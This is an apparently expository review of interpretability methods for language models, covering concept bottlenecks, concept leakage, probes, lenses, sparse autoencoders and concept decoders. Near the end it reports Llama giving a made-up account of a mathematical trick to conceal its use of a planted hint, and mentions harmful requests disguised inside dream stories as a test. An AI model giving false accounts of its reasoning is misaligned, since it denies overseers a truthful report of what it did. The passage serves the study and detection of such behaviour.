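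### SenseBERT and concept bottlenecks

SenseBERT's predicted supersense fails the first condition. Unlike a gate, it has no causal role in the word prediction, because the model doesn't use it to score words. But its name is better supported than a gate's, because training directly rewarded SenseBERT for predicting WordNet's categories, while a gate's name rests on a few selected examples.

A strict concept bottleneck would have both. The model first predicts named concepts, then computes its output from those concepts alone. Steerling-8B, the language model of Madsen and colleagues, is less strict. It splits the context vector h into a sum of named concept vectors (k), a sum of learned concept vectors without names (u), and a remainder (ε), and then adds the parts up again:

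h̄ = k + u + ε, where ε = h − k − u

The model scores words from h̄, so every score splits exactly into contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. But substituting the second formula into the first gives h̄ = h, whatever the concepts are. Suppose "dollars" has a score of 5, with 3 from named concepts, 1 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the remainder. Setting the named concepts to zero before the model computes the remainder increases the remainder to 4, so the score stays at 5. Setting them to zero afterwards reduces the score to 2, as the explanation predicts.

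The exact split therefore follows from arithmetic and is not evidence that the model relied on its concepts. Whether it did depends on training. Madsen and colleagues randomly deleted parts of the remainder, at a rate of 10 percent at first and 30 percent later, so that the model would learn to predict words without it. Removing the remainder entirely would have given the concepts a 100 percent share by construction, but it harmed the model's abilities too much.

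They report that the concepts account for 0.876 of the predictions on average. This figure overstates the role of the labels because it includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one. It also adds up absolute values, so contributions that cancel out still count. If the named concepts contributed 5, the unnamed ones −5 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 10/11, or 0.91, even though the word's whole score would come from the remainder.

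Validity was also a problem. Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model by adding a concept's vector to its internal numbers, but about a third of the concepts, mainly rarer ones, never switched on at any strength. They attribute this to the lack of such edits in training. They later included these edits in a further training stage of 150 billion tokens. A language model judge then rated the presence of the intended concept in the text at 1.25 out of 2, up from 1.07. Most of this gain may have come from other changes made in the same stage. In a smaller run that isolated the steering practice, presence rose only from 1.21 to 1.24, although text quality improved from 0.99 to 1.14.

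Madsen and colleagues tested interpretation by showing nine human annotators the words most typical of the texts tagged with a concept, without the concept's name. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of their responses and found the words incoherent in 17 percent. In a second round, annotators rated several names for each list of words without knowing where the names came from. The library's names, written by a language model, averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less.

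The word lists came from tagged text, so the study shows that the names fit the tags, but not that the model's variables learned what the tags describe. Two other measurements address that. In the first, a language model rated how well each concept's name matches the tokens whose scores the concept raises most, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. This tests how the variable affects the output but not which contexts activate it.

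The second measurement covers the contexts. It compares the predicted concepts with the tags on new text, and the loss was 0.002. A low loss is easy to get here because nearly all of the 33,732 possible labels are absent from any given passage. If a passage had ten of them, a model that gave every label the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0027.

### Leakage

A variable can have the effect given in an explanation and still encode information not covered by its name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable named "sports" that also encodes gender. The number attached to "sports" correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the variable, so the explanation is causally faithful, but it is misleading because part of the effect comes from gender. They trace the idea of this problem, called concept leakage, to 2021 work by Mahinpei and colleagues.

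*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of clothing images and links the concept "tops" to three classes: T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. Someone who knew only that a garment was a top would have to guess which class it belonged to, and would be right a third of the time if the classes were equally common. But a model's value for "tops" is a number between 0 and 1, and it could be, say, 0.7 for T-shirts, 0.8 for shirts and 0.9 for pullovers. A reader would see "tops" detected every time, while the next layer could use the different values to tell the three classes apart.

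Kalampalikis and colleagues measure leakage by the accuracy that the true concepts can't explain:

leakage = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

If the model in the example classified 90 percent of the tops correctly, its leakage would be about 57 points. A result of zero is less informative because a model can leak information about some items and make enough mistakes on others to stay below the limit.

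Kalampalikis and colleagues point out that the measure also doesn't suit models that have a legitimate second route for information. Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts and remainder are such routes. Another obstacle for language models is that it is hard to work out how well anyone could predict the next word from its true concepts alone.

Leakage can make a correct edit produce a wrong prediction. Suppose a model correctly classifies a T-shirt with "tops" at 0.7, and a person raises the value to 1 because the garment is clearly a top. The next layer has learned to associate high values with pullovers, so the prediction changes to pullover. Kalampalikis and colleagues note that corrections to leaky models can lower accuracy for this reason.

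The sememe-driven model leaves a lot of room for leakage because the loss trains its gates only through the words, so a gate can learn to respond to anything that helps rank the senses it affects. However, the context vector also enters the bilinear scores directly. Unlabelled information can reach the words more easily this way, so there is less benefit to encoding it in the gates. In both this model and Steerling-8B, a second route can reduce leakage into the labels, but the labels then account for less of the prediction.

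### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to round every concept to yes or no. In the clothing example, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would all become 1, and the next layer could no longer distinguish the tops. But rounding doesn't stop a model from using irrelevant concepts. If the model marked T-shirts with one unrelated label and pullovers with another, the next layer could still identify the class from the combination of labels.

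Developers can also train the layer after the concepts on correct labels instead of predicted ones, so that it never learns to read fine differences in the values. Steerling-8B did this only partly. Its concepts always came from the tags at the start of training, but only half the time by the end of the main run. By the end of the further stage, the model used only its own predictions, as it must in normal use, because new text has no tags. But Madsen and colleagues themselves explain that relying on predicted concepts lets the word loss push extra information into them, so the protection was weakest at the end.

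They also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed concepts. Their measure of overlap stayed low for most of the main run, then rose to a peak of about 2.7 in the last third, when the model was relying more on its own predictions. It fell from 1.907 at the end of that run to 1.546 after the further stage, which used a revised penalty, a drop of 19 percent. The measure detects only linear relationships between the two groups. It also can't detect gender inside "sports" if the unnamed concepts contain nothing similar, so the drop in overlap doesn't show that leakage fell.

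Kalampalikis and colleagues instead restrict which concepts can influence which classes. A designer draws a graph of permitted connections, and the network has no others. If the graph links T-shirts only to "tops", the value for a season can't affect the T-shirt prediction. The researchers report that such models can avoid leakage in their experiments without rounding. But in principle the value for "tops" could still differ between kinds of tops, so the graph seems better suited to keeping irrelevant concepts from influencing a class than to keeping extra information out of each concept's value.

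In the sememe-driven model, HowNet's links work like such a graph. The gate for fruit can't raise the score of "keyboard" because HowNet doesn't link the two, even if the gate has learned to respond to things other than fruit.

### Changing a label and measuring the effect

The most direct test of causal faithfulness is to write down what an explanation predicts, change the label and compare the prediction with the result. For the orchard sentence, a faithful reading correctly predicts that closing the fruit gate takes 2.7 from the fruit sense of "apple" and 1.8 from "pear". Someone who took the gates as a ranked list of reasons might wrongly predict that "apple" drops out of first place. The test can therefore distinguish a faithful reading of the same numbers from an unfaithful one.

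A result from one sentence is weak evidence. A proper test would cover many contexts, keep the edited values within their normal range and include a control, such as changing a few random labels by the same amount. Otherwise, a large effect might only show that the model is sensitive to edits in general.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, 2026) ran a test with such controls on a different kind of explanation, the reasoning that language models write before answering. Five open models answered questions from four collections, once directly and once after writing their reasoning. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a post-hoc method that splits a network's internal numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They identified the features active at the answer in both runs, removed them from the direct run and measured how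 far the probability of the answer fell.

Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of random features active in only one run had almost none, even when the removals were equal in magnitude. The shared features therefore mattered as a group, most of all in the middle to late layers. Some of them may have related to things all the answers had in common, such as their format.

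The amount of overlap between the runs, by contrast, barely predicted the size of the effect. When overlap was above its median, the effect was above its median in 54 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two were unrelated. Wang and colleagues also found that the written reasoning sometimes omitted shared features that mattered.

The study compared features, not predicted labels, so its figures don't carry over to sememes. But it is a warning against the common assumption that a model used its labels if they match the predicted word well. Researchers still have to change the labels to find out whether the model used them.

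### Swapping names and withholding words

Editing a label can't test its name, because every edit would have the same effect if someone had exchanged the names of two gates.

To test a gate's name, researchers can show people the contexts in which the gate opens widest, along with its real name and several names taken from other gates. If people choose the real name no more often than the others, it doesn't describe the gate. The second round of the study by Madsen and colleagues used this design, with names from similar concepts as decoys, but it used tagged text. To test the model, researchers would instead use contexts that activate the model's own variable. The decoys should include closely related names, such as "vegetable" for "fruit", because an easy choice would make even a vague label look accurate.

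Words outside the vocabulary need a different test because the model doesn't score them, so their labels can't have contributed to a score. In the Albanian example, the labels "politics" and "person" can't be reasons why the model predicted the prime minister's name, because it didn't predict that name.

When a word is missing from the vocabulary, its label is itself a prediction, and researchers can check its accuracy by withholding annotated words from the vocabulary. Accurate labels would be useful for guessing what kind of word is missing, even if they failed every test of causal faithfulness. SenseBERT's supersenses could be accurate for withheld words although the model never uses them to predict a word.

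### Do concept labels help people decide?

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested concept labels on 705 people across two studies. Participants decided whether emails were fraudulent in the first study, and which of two sparrow species a photo showed in the second. Each person classified ten items. The model was right about eight of them, and it computed its answers from six yes-or-no concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

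One group worked alone, and another saw only the model's answer. A third group also saw the concepts, and a fourth could change them and see how the answer changed. The table gives the percentage of items that participants classified correctly.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Model's answer | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

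With emails, all three kinds of support helped, and the differences between them were too small to be reliable. With birds, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone, but they didn't do significantly better than people who saw the answer without concepts.

For emails, fixed concepts helped most clearly when the model was wrong. People who saw the concepts classified 68 percent of those emails correctly, while people who saw only the model's answer classified 55 percent correctly. The concepts apparently helped some people notice the model's mistakes.

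Participants edited wrongly detected concepts more often than correct ones. With birds, they changed 33 percent of the wrongly detected concepts and 5 percent of the correct ones. With emails, where it is often debatable whether a concept applies, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. Editing was associated with better decisions only for birds, where accuracy was 88 percent on edited items and 79 percent on the rest.

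About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Without them, the group's accuracy on birds was 86 percent, which was higher than that of people who saw only the answer, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Those who chose to edit may have been more motivated to begin with. Bogani and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because leaving out people who never edited made no difference with emails.

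Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who edited concepts were also slightly less convinced that the system could outperform a novice. They had seen it make mistakes about things they could check for themselves.

The labels in these studies were likely to be causally faithful, because the final step used only the six concepts and the researchers trained it separately from the part that detects them, which is one of the remedies for leakage. Even so, the labels had only a modest advantage over a bare answer. The studies also can't show whether faithfulness produced that advantage, because no group saw plausible labels unrelated to the model's calculation. Unfaithful explanations could help people too, as would those from Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation when its answer is wrong.

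Labels for a missing word will probably help less than labels for a bird. A participant could check in the photo whether the bird's chest was striped, but a reader who sees "politics" before a missing name can only compare that label with the surrounding sentence, which the model also used to produce it.

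## Can the same labels be read off an ordinary language model afterwards?

Most language models have no gates, supersenses or concept layer, but researchers can still look for the same information in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes at each position in the text. If the activations before "dollars" encode that a currency comes next, a post-hoc method may recover that label without changing the model. Researchers need further experiments to find out whether the model used the information to predict the word.

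### Probes

To build a probe, or small classifier, for "currency", researchers run a finished model on many sentences, record its activations just before each word, and note whether that word names a currency. They train the probe on some of these examples and test it on the rest, while the language model stays the same. A common probe has this form:

P(currency) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number and σ is the sigmoid function. A gate in the sememe-driven model has the same formula, but its output scales the word scores, while the language model never uses the probe's output. The probe's name has direct support because the probe learns from correct labels, whereas the gate was not trained to match its name.

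A probe could also label words that have no vocabulary entry. Researchers could train it on words with known categories and apply it at the position just before an unfamiliar name. Its accuracy on names withheld from training would show how reliable its labels are.

But Madsen and colleagues warn that the model may not use what an accurate probe reads. Suppose the activations are two numbers, both 1 before a currency and 0 otherwise, and the model computes the score of "dollars" as three times the first number. A probe that reads only the second number will always be right, as will one that reads only the first. But before a currency, setting the second number to 0 leaves the score at 3, while setting the first to 0 lowers the score to 0.

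A flexible probe may also memorise the labels instead of finding them in the activations. To check for this, researchers give every word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it, which is called a control task. If a probe were right 95 percent of the time for currencies and 90 percent for random labels, its success would reveal little about how the model organises meaning. The currency result would be much more informative if accuracy on random labels were only 55 percent. Even then, the control task wouldn't show whether the model uses the label.

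To test that, researchers have to remove or replace the information and see whether the prediction changes. If d is the direction that the probe reads, scaled to a length of 1, they can subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

Removing the direction (1, 0) from activations of (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Researchers should also remove random directions for comparison. If removing the original direction changes nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may also store the same information elsewhere.

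### Reading activations as words

The logit lens applies the model's usual scoring step to the activations of an intermediate layer, skipping the layers after it, and produces a ranked list of words. It needs no labels or training. It works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers encode information differently, so their lists are often hard to interpret.

The study behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which appeared in July as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in the activations affect the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, J, that converts the layer's activations into the format of the last layer. Apart from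 a rescaling step, the lens is

lens(h) = softmax(W J h)

where W contains the output vectors of all vocabulary entries. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged. Because J includes effects on later positions, a word near the top of the list is one that the activations tend to make the model write at some point, though not necessarily next.

For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the list included "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Another method, the tuned lens, trains a conversion for each layer to match the model's final predictions. The researchers found that it tends to show the answer early and miss such intermediate steps.

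The logit lens and the Jacobian lens can describe activations only with entries from the model's vocabulary. A concept whose name takes several tokens has no direction of its own in the main version of the Jacobian lens, although the researchers also describe an extension for phrases. An unfamiliar politician's name could therefore show up only as words in the vocabulary, such as "politician" or "minister". These words might serve as labels, but a lens could also list "minister" because the text is about ministers.

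The lists often omit the category of the next word. In one test, the model read a passage that had to continue with an adjective. When the researchers asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When they asked which part of speech would come next, related words appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model predicted an adjective without the label appearing, so a label's absence doesn't show that the model ignored the category.

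### When a readable label has no effect

Researchers can also use the Jacobian lens to edit activations. They measure how strongly the directions for two words are present, then exchange the two values. When they exchanged "spider" and "ant" in the example above, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with this kind of unstated intermediate step, the swap made the new answer the most likely one in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

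The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to test whether an intermediate word has this effect only because its direction contains some of the answer, for example if the direction for "ant" included a little of "6". Swapping the intermediate words took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model used the intermediate word before it had computed the answer.

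The same label can affect the model's output in some tasks but not others. The researchers gave the model four kinds of task for each of eight passages. For a Spanish passage, it had to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the text, or detect a switch to another language. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four. When the researchers replaced it with "French", the model named the language as French, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

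The model must have represented Spanish in some other way to continue the passage. So the label was true and the model used the fact it describes, but it didn't use the copy that the lens displays. This is a serious limitation, because sememes and supersenses are meant to explain the next-word predictions a model makes when it continues a text.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also includes an experiment on probes. For each of 90 questions with an unstated intermediate concept, such as China, the researchers computed a probe direction by averaging the activations over prompts that imply the concept and subtracting the average over all the concepts. They then split this direction into two parts, one that they could reproduce using at most 25 of the lens's word directions and the remainder.

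| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| The part made of word directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant word directions held fixed | 6% |

The part made of word directions typically accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance but produced most of its effect, so most of what a probe picks up may have little effect on the answer. The lens also has gaps. Swaps of number words often failed, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because it represents them in directions that don't match the vocabulary entries.

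### Features first, names later

Probes need a label chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds its features without labels, and researchers name them later. It approximates the activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σ z_j d_j

Each feature j has a direction d_j and an activity z_j, and b is a fixed list of numbers. An encoder computes the activities from x, and a decoder adds up the directions, weighted by their activities. Standard training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total activity, so most features have zero activity at any given position. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google whose activations have 2,304 numbers.

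A language model named each feature by writing a short description based on up to 15 passages in which the feature was most active. A second language model then used the description to predict which of 100 other passages activated the feature. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5. This produces a list of labels like HowNet's, but derived from the activations of the model being explained. The list also depends on the training run, because the features are sensitive to settings and random starting values.

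Korznikov and colleagues first tested whether autoencoders can recover known features from artificial activations. They generated the activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, mainly the most frequent ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent. If real models behave similarly, autoencoders will miss many features for rare categories of words.

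They then compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones on real activations. In one baseline, the directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, which largely fixed the contexts that activate each feature. A third baseline let the directions change but kept their cosine similarity to the random starting values at 0.8 or higher. (A cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

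The third baseline came close to ordinary training on every measure. It accounted for 79 percent of the variance and its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 85 percent and 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder of the same type. It also did as well in a test of causal editing, which involves changing one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. Ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and the third baseline reached 0.78 in one setting.

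Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of these tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders. They conclude that high scores on the tests don't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. But this baseline could still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have one of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that value, and the encoder could still learn when each feature should be active. The stricter baselines did clearly worse, accounting for only 58 and 60 percent of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on causal editing.

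There is more reason for caution about names, because about 30 percent of the features had descriptions that scored above 0.7 even with random encoder weights. Searching for the single feature that best matches a concept is also unreliable, because among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept such as "currency" by chance. Features with random directions predicted concepts such as professions and news topics with 70 percent accuracy, the same as ordinary features, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

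### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Some features may indicate whether a model is familiar with a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for such features in Gemma 2. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an item as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong.

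For every feature, the researchers calculated the difference between how often it was active at the last token of known names and of unknown names. They chose the features that best separated the two groups across all four types of name. One feature was active for unknown names, including altered ones such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", and another was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men". The unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, so these features don't seem to be specific to the original list.

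Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether the features affect what the model does. They asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it already declined to answer:

- When they added the direction for unknown names to the activations, the model declined nearly every question.
- When they added the direction for known names, it declined slightly less often. In one example, it made up an answer about an invented player called Wilson Brown, whom it had previously said it couldn't identify.
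- When they changed the model's weights so that no part of the network could write to the direction for unknown names, it declined far less often.

The last result is the best evidence that the model normally uses this direction. The added directions were about twice as long as the whole list of activations, so the edits were far outside the normal range and don't meet Madsen and colleagues' validity condition. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

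Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Some of the model's attention units, called heads, collect facts from a name and pass them to the position where the model answers. Adding the unknown-name direction made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was well known.

The unknown-name feature is the closest counterpart in current models to a label for a word the model doesn't know, but it provides different information from a sememe. Before the Albanian prime minister's name, the sememes "politics" and "person" describe what kind of word the model expects. The unknown-name feature becomes active only after the model has read the name, and it indicates whether the model can recall facts about the name, not whether it belongs to a politician or a song. A reader who wanted both would need a separate probe for the category.

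### Asking a second model about the activations

Reading thousands of features is slow, so some researchers train a second language model to interpret them. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built such a system for Llama 3.1 8B in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. An encoder reads the model's activations and keeps the 16 most active of 32,768 concepts at each token. A decoder, an adapted copy of the same language model, receives only these concepts and a question in plain English, such as whether the model is taking a shortcut. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions.

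Huang and colleagues trained the system on web text divided into segments of 16 tokens. Llama processed two segments, and the encoder passed concepts from the second to the decoder, which learned to predict the third. They then trained the decoder on questions about what Llama had assumed about its users. They generated names for the concepts only after the first stage of training.

The decoder sometimes revealed things that Llama's own answers left out. In one test, Huang and colleagues asked Llama for large prime numbers and included the answer as a secret hint. When they later asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama's answers tended to describe a made-up mathematical trick, while the decoder's output more often mentioned the hint. In another test, they hid harmful requests in a story about a dream. The decoder identified the harmful request in 50 percent of cases, compared with less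 than 30 percent for every other method.

However, the decoder revealed the hint most often when Huang and colleagues removed the concept layer and gave it the full activations, which left readers no concepts to inspect. On one type of disguised harmful request, this change more than tripled the decoder's success.

The concepts' names can also describe their roles poorly. For a prompt that described the user as male, the relevant concepts included one named after the token "Jeff" and another after the name "Luis". The decoder could plausibly use male names as a sign that the user is a man, but a reader would probably not guess this from the list.

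The evidence that Llama uses the concepts is indirect. Its refusals of harmful requests usually mentioned safety, but in about half the cases the decoder's explanation was legal liability. A concept partly described as relating to legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases. But its description also covers full stops and references to future events, so it may be active in many unrelated texts. The decoder takes these concepts as input, so a match between them and its answer shows that the answer fits the input, not that legal concerns caused the refusal. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to test directly why a refusal occurred.

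Their second example has better support. Llama often rates 9.11 as greater than 9.9, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90 percent of such comparisons. Earlier work had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error. Reading the model's concepts can't replace that experiment, which edited the model itself.

### Adding a concept layer to a finished model

A post-hoc concept bottleneck adds a concept layer and a new classifier to a finished network. Developers train only these two parts and leave the original network unchanged. The new classifier uses the concepts to produce its answer, so they affect that answer by design, but they don't explain how the original network made its predictions.

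In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) examined whether the concepts in image classifiers match their names. They used bird photos, general image collections and an artificial dataset in which the correct concepts are known. As a control, they replaced the trained concept layer with random weights, which makes the concepts meaningless. They report that such models can still classify images with competitive accuracy.

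A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose the activations are a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, and two meaningless concepts have the values

c₁ = a₁ + a₂ = 3

c₂ = a₁ − a₂ = 1

Half the sum of the concepts is 2 and half their difference is 1, so a classifier can recover both activations exactly. It could then make the same predictions as the original network, whatever the concepts were named. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the activations vary in only m independent directions and the original classifier is linear, m random concepts are enough to reproduce its predictions exactly. For example, activations with 2,000 numbers that vary in only 50 independent directions would need 50 random concepts. This is an extreme case of leakage, because the concepts carry all the information the classifier needs but not what their names describe.

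Trained concepts can also go wrong because of their training data. Developers rarely have concept labels for the images they want to classify, so they may train the concept layer on a different, annotated collection. The layer may then fail on the new images because a concept can look different in them. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the error on the new images is at most the error on the annotated ones plus a term that grows with the difference between the two collections. They estimate this difference by training a classifier to tell the collections apart. If the classifier can do so easily, the concepts are less trustworthy.

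Alternatively, developers can have another AI model label the images, but the labels will include that model's mistakes. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many images, but systematic ones don't. If the labelling model always marks "sky" and "clouds" together, the concept layer will learn to do the same.

Both problems probably affect labels for words too. A probe for "currency" trained on financial news could fail on a novel. If researchers took its training labels from HowNet without working out which sense each word had, every "apple" would count as both a fruit and a computer brand. SenseBERT's training partly overcomes this ambiguity, but a simple probe would learn some of the wrong labels.

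### Labels built in or read off afterwards

Post-hoc methods work on existing models and take little compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Huang and colleagues used 72 million tokens for the first stage of their main system. Building labels in requires training the language model itself, which took 1.2 trillion tokens for Steerling-8B before its further training stage. Someone who wants to know what a widely used model computed can't find out from a different model with built-in labels.

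Researchers using a post-hoc method must show by experiment that a label affects the prediction, and they can't assume that the result carries over to other tasks. For example, the swap from Spanish to French changed the model's answers about a passage but not how it continued the passage. In the sememe-driven model, by contrast, the effect of a gate on a word's score follows from the formula.

Researchers still have to test a built-in label's name. Probes learn from correct labels, so researchers can measure their accuracy directly. Features from a sparse autoencoder start without correct labels, so researchers have to check each feature's name on new text and its effect by editing the model, as Ferrando and colleagues did for unfamiliar names.

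Sub-word models also allow a causal test that word-level models don't, because they assign probabilities even to names outside their vocabulary. Researchers could replace the direction for "politician" with the one for "river" just before a rare surname and measure how much the probability of the whole name falls. If it fell much more than it does after swapping two unrelated directions, the label would have helped the model predict the name.
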